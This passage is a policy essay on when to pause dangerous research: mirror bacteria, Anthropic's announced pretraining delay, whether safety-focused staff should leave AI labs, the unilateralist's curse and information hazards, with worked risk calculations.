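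Several American funders then said they would not pay for the creation of mirror life. A UNESCO committee recommended a worldwide moratorium, but by early 2026 no major scientific body had imposed one. The main British research funder only added the subject to its guidance on research that people might misuse. The American policy of July 2026 goes further and includes the creation of mirror organisms, in a footnote, among the outcomes it prohibits. The scientists who issued the warning don't believe anyone is now trying to build mirror bacteria.

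Some scientists think the warning went too far. David Perrin, a chemist at the University of British Columbia, told the American Association of Immunologists (AAI) that the *Science* article exaggerated the danger, although the technical report was more careful. According to AAI, he wanted more discussion of how the immune system could respond and of the many drugs doctors could try. The report acknowledges that some immune defences depend less on handedness and might still work. Computer simulations by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, suggest that few existing antibiotics would work, which weakens Perrin's point about drugs. The evidence on immunity is less clear, and the centre has listed experiments that could improve it without bringing anyone closer to making a mirror cell.

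At the National Academies workshop, one speaker said it was too early to choose measures for reducing the risk from mirror life, and another wanted clear technical milestones at which scientists would stop and review the evidence. In July 2026, Kalra and colleagues argued against waiting because there are few reliable early warning signs. They want preventive measures in place before anyone creates the first mirror organism. They also want the United States to promise never to build mirror life, even if it suspects a rival of doing so, and to work openly with China.

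The case for refusing to build a whole mirror cell is strong even if Perrin is right. Suppose that giving up mirror cells would cost $10 billion in lost benefits and that a disaster would cost $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's output. Refusal is worthwhile if building the cell has more than a 0.01% chance of causing the disaster. Someone who believes the danger is exaggerated could still put the chance above that level. Refusing early also sacrifices little, because few laboratories have invested much in the work, whereas the flu researchers had already made their viruses when they had to decide.

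The steps towards a mirror cell are harder to decide about. A mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the machine that makes proteins in cells, could make mirror drugs easier to produce but might also bring mirror life closer. One speaker at the workshop thought the limit on research might belong there. Assuming the ribosome's benefits were worth $100 billion, the same calculation would justify a ban only if making it raised the chance of disaster by more than 0.1 percentage points. Nobody has good evidence on whether it would, so further research on the risk is more valuable for the ribosome than for the whole cell.

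### Anthropic's delay

AI companies are making similar decisions about systems they expect to build within months. On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. Anthropic wanted time to improve security and alignment (how reliably the model does what people intend). Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

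The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or 5% to 7% of its length. The announcement suggests that one reason is Anthropic's continuing smaller-scale research. Competition is probably another, because if a rival is three days behind the leader, a year-long pause by the leader postpones the danger by only three days.

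The estimate does not measure whether the next model will be safer. If six weeks of extra work cut the chance that this model kills everyone by 0.01 percentage points, it would save about 830,000 lives in expectation, even if dangerous AI arrived on the same day as before. The actual benefit depends on what the company learns in those six weeks and whether it would postpone training again if the results were bad. A fixed restart date gives the company a reason to resume training regardless of what it finds. A stronger commitment would specify in advance which tests the safeguards must pass.

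Amodei has also argued, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that governments move too slowly for AI. This is a good reason for a company to act before the law requires it, but one company's restraint can't replace rules that bind its rivals. A delay by one company could still help if it makes it easier to arrange a joint pause, like those by the leading researchers in the field at Asilomar and in 2012.

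### Should safety-minded staff leave?

On October 8, 2026, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. There are good reasons to take this advice. Safety research can make a product easier to sell, as an earlier section explained, and a respected safety team may lead the public to trust a company more than its conduct warrants. People who leave can also speak more freely and help governments that lack expertise.

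The case for staying is that the most capable models exist only inside the companies, so some dangers are hard to study anywhere else. Someone inside may also be able to delay a release or report a problem before it becomes public. Evan Hubinger works at Anthropic despite his high estimate of the extinction risk, so great concern about AI does not always lead people to resign.

Whether an employee should stay or leave depends on who would take over the job. Suppose that the employee's work removes three units of risk on balance, a replacement's would remove one, and the employee could remove 2.5 units by advising a government. Staying would then remove only two units more than the replacement would, so the employee should leave. If the replacement would achieve nothing, the difference would be three units, and the employee should stay. People in easily filled posts therefore have more reason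 to leave than the few who can stop a dangerous project.

A mass resignation, unlike a single one, might force the company to slow down because it couldn't replace everyone. But if the most worried people leave, those who remain will be more optimistic on average, and they will decide whether the next model is safe. Employees who are willing to resign together might achieve more by first telling the company what would make them stay.

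### The most optimistic group decides

When any of several groups can act alone, a dangerous project goes ahead if just one of them misjudges it. This is the unilateralist's curse, described earlier for funders. If ten groups each have a 10% chance of misjudging a harmful project, there is a 65% chance that at least one proceeds. With 14 groups, the number of laboratories working on altered bird flu in 2017, the chance is 77%. To keep the total chance at 1% among ten groups, each could be wrong only about once in a thousand times. Improving the average group's judgement helps little if one group remains overconfident.

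The problem arises even if everyone is honest and careful. Suppose the project's true value is −1, and the groups' estimates vary around that figure, with one in ten above zero. The highest of ten estimates will then average about +0.2. The group with that estimate will go ahead, believing the others are too timid. If the groups make the same mistakes because they read the same papers, there are in effect fewer independent judgements, and the chance that someone proceeds falls towards 10%.

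One remedy is majority rule, under which the ten groups act only if at least six of them approve. This cuts the chance of wrongly proceeding from 65% to about 1 in 7,000. But a majority will also stop good but unfashionable work. If each group has only a 30% chance of recognising a good project, a majority will approve it less than 5% of the time. The rule is therefore best saved for research that might do irreversible harm.

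A group can also correct for the curse on its own by asking why no other group has gone ahead. Suppose that 70% of groups would approve a good project and 10% would approve a harmful one. If nine other groups have examined the project and declined, their refusals raise the odds that it is harmful by a factor of 3⁹, or about 20,000. The group's own approval lowers those odds by a factor of only seven. Real groups are not fully independent, so the true factor for the refusals would be smaller. Other groups' inaction is also weak evidence of harm if they lacked the money or never considered the idea.

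The four cases differ in how easily one group could continue the research while others paused. In 1974, few laboratories had the necessary skills, and the main funders supported the pause. The 2012 pause depended on 39 signatories, and the 2014 pause on one government's funding. Mirror life is harder to control in the long run because, as Kalra and colleagues point out, anyone who created it could endanger the whole world, and the materials and skills are widely available. Only a few companies lead AI development, so a joint pause is at least possible to organise, but any company that stopped alone would lose money and influence.

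### Warnings can spread the danger

An information hazard is a risk that comes from spreading true information. Security experts feared that terrorists could use the H5N1 papers as a blueprint, and in November 2011 the US biosecurity advisory board recommended publishing them without the methods, a restriction it had never asked for before. The Dutch government made Fouchier apply for an export licence. Then a World Health Organization panel recommended full publication, and in March 2012 the American board did too. Critics thought the board had given in to pressure from scientists.

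Journals rarely stop such papers. Rozell cites a survey of 155 life-science journals in which fewer than a tenth had a written policy on research with both peaceful and harmful uses, or reported reviewing any such research in the previous five years. The publisher of *Nature* looked at 74,000 biology manuscripts over three years, flagged 28 for security concerns and rejected none of them on those grounds. In 2018 Canadian virologists published their synthesis of the extinct horsepox virus after a journal's committee had approved the paper. They said the work could lead to a safer smallpox vaccine. Critics replied that a safe vaccine already existed and that the paper would help someone recreate smallpox. The unilateralist's curse applies here too, because researchers rejected by one journal can try others, and the information becomes public if any one of them accepts the paper.

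A warning that describes no methods can still cause harm, because malicious people can learn from it which technology to look into. It can be worth publishing anyway. Suppose that 20 laboratories don't know that a line of research is dangerous, and each has a 1% chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is about 18%. If a public warning cuts each laboratory's chance to 0.1% but attracts five malicious groups with a 1% chance each, the total falls to about 7%. If it attracted 20 such groups, the total would be about 20%, and the warning would do slightly more harm than good.

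Scientists can improve these odds by describing a danger without explaining how to produce it, and by sharing technical details only with people who need them for vaccines or safety reviews. This is harder when outsiders need the details to check the claim. The scientists who warned about mirror life published their long technical report, which let critics such as Perrin examine the evidence but also gave everyone else a detailed account of the subject. Kalra and colleagues consider secrecy impractical and likely to make rival countries suspicious. Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life*, want governments to explain the danger openly, with careful analogies and prepared answers to likely objections.

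Openness about the dangers of mirror life is easier to justify while no terrorist can build a mirror bacterium, as is the case in 2026, because funders can already refuse to pay for one. There was a stronger case for withholding details of the bird flu experiments, at least for a while, because a skilled laboratory might have been able to repeat them soon after reading the methods. The case for openness about AI is somewhere in between. Warnings may persuade governments to regulate it, but a company that announces how powerful its next system will be also gives its rivals a reason to hurry.
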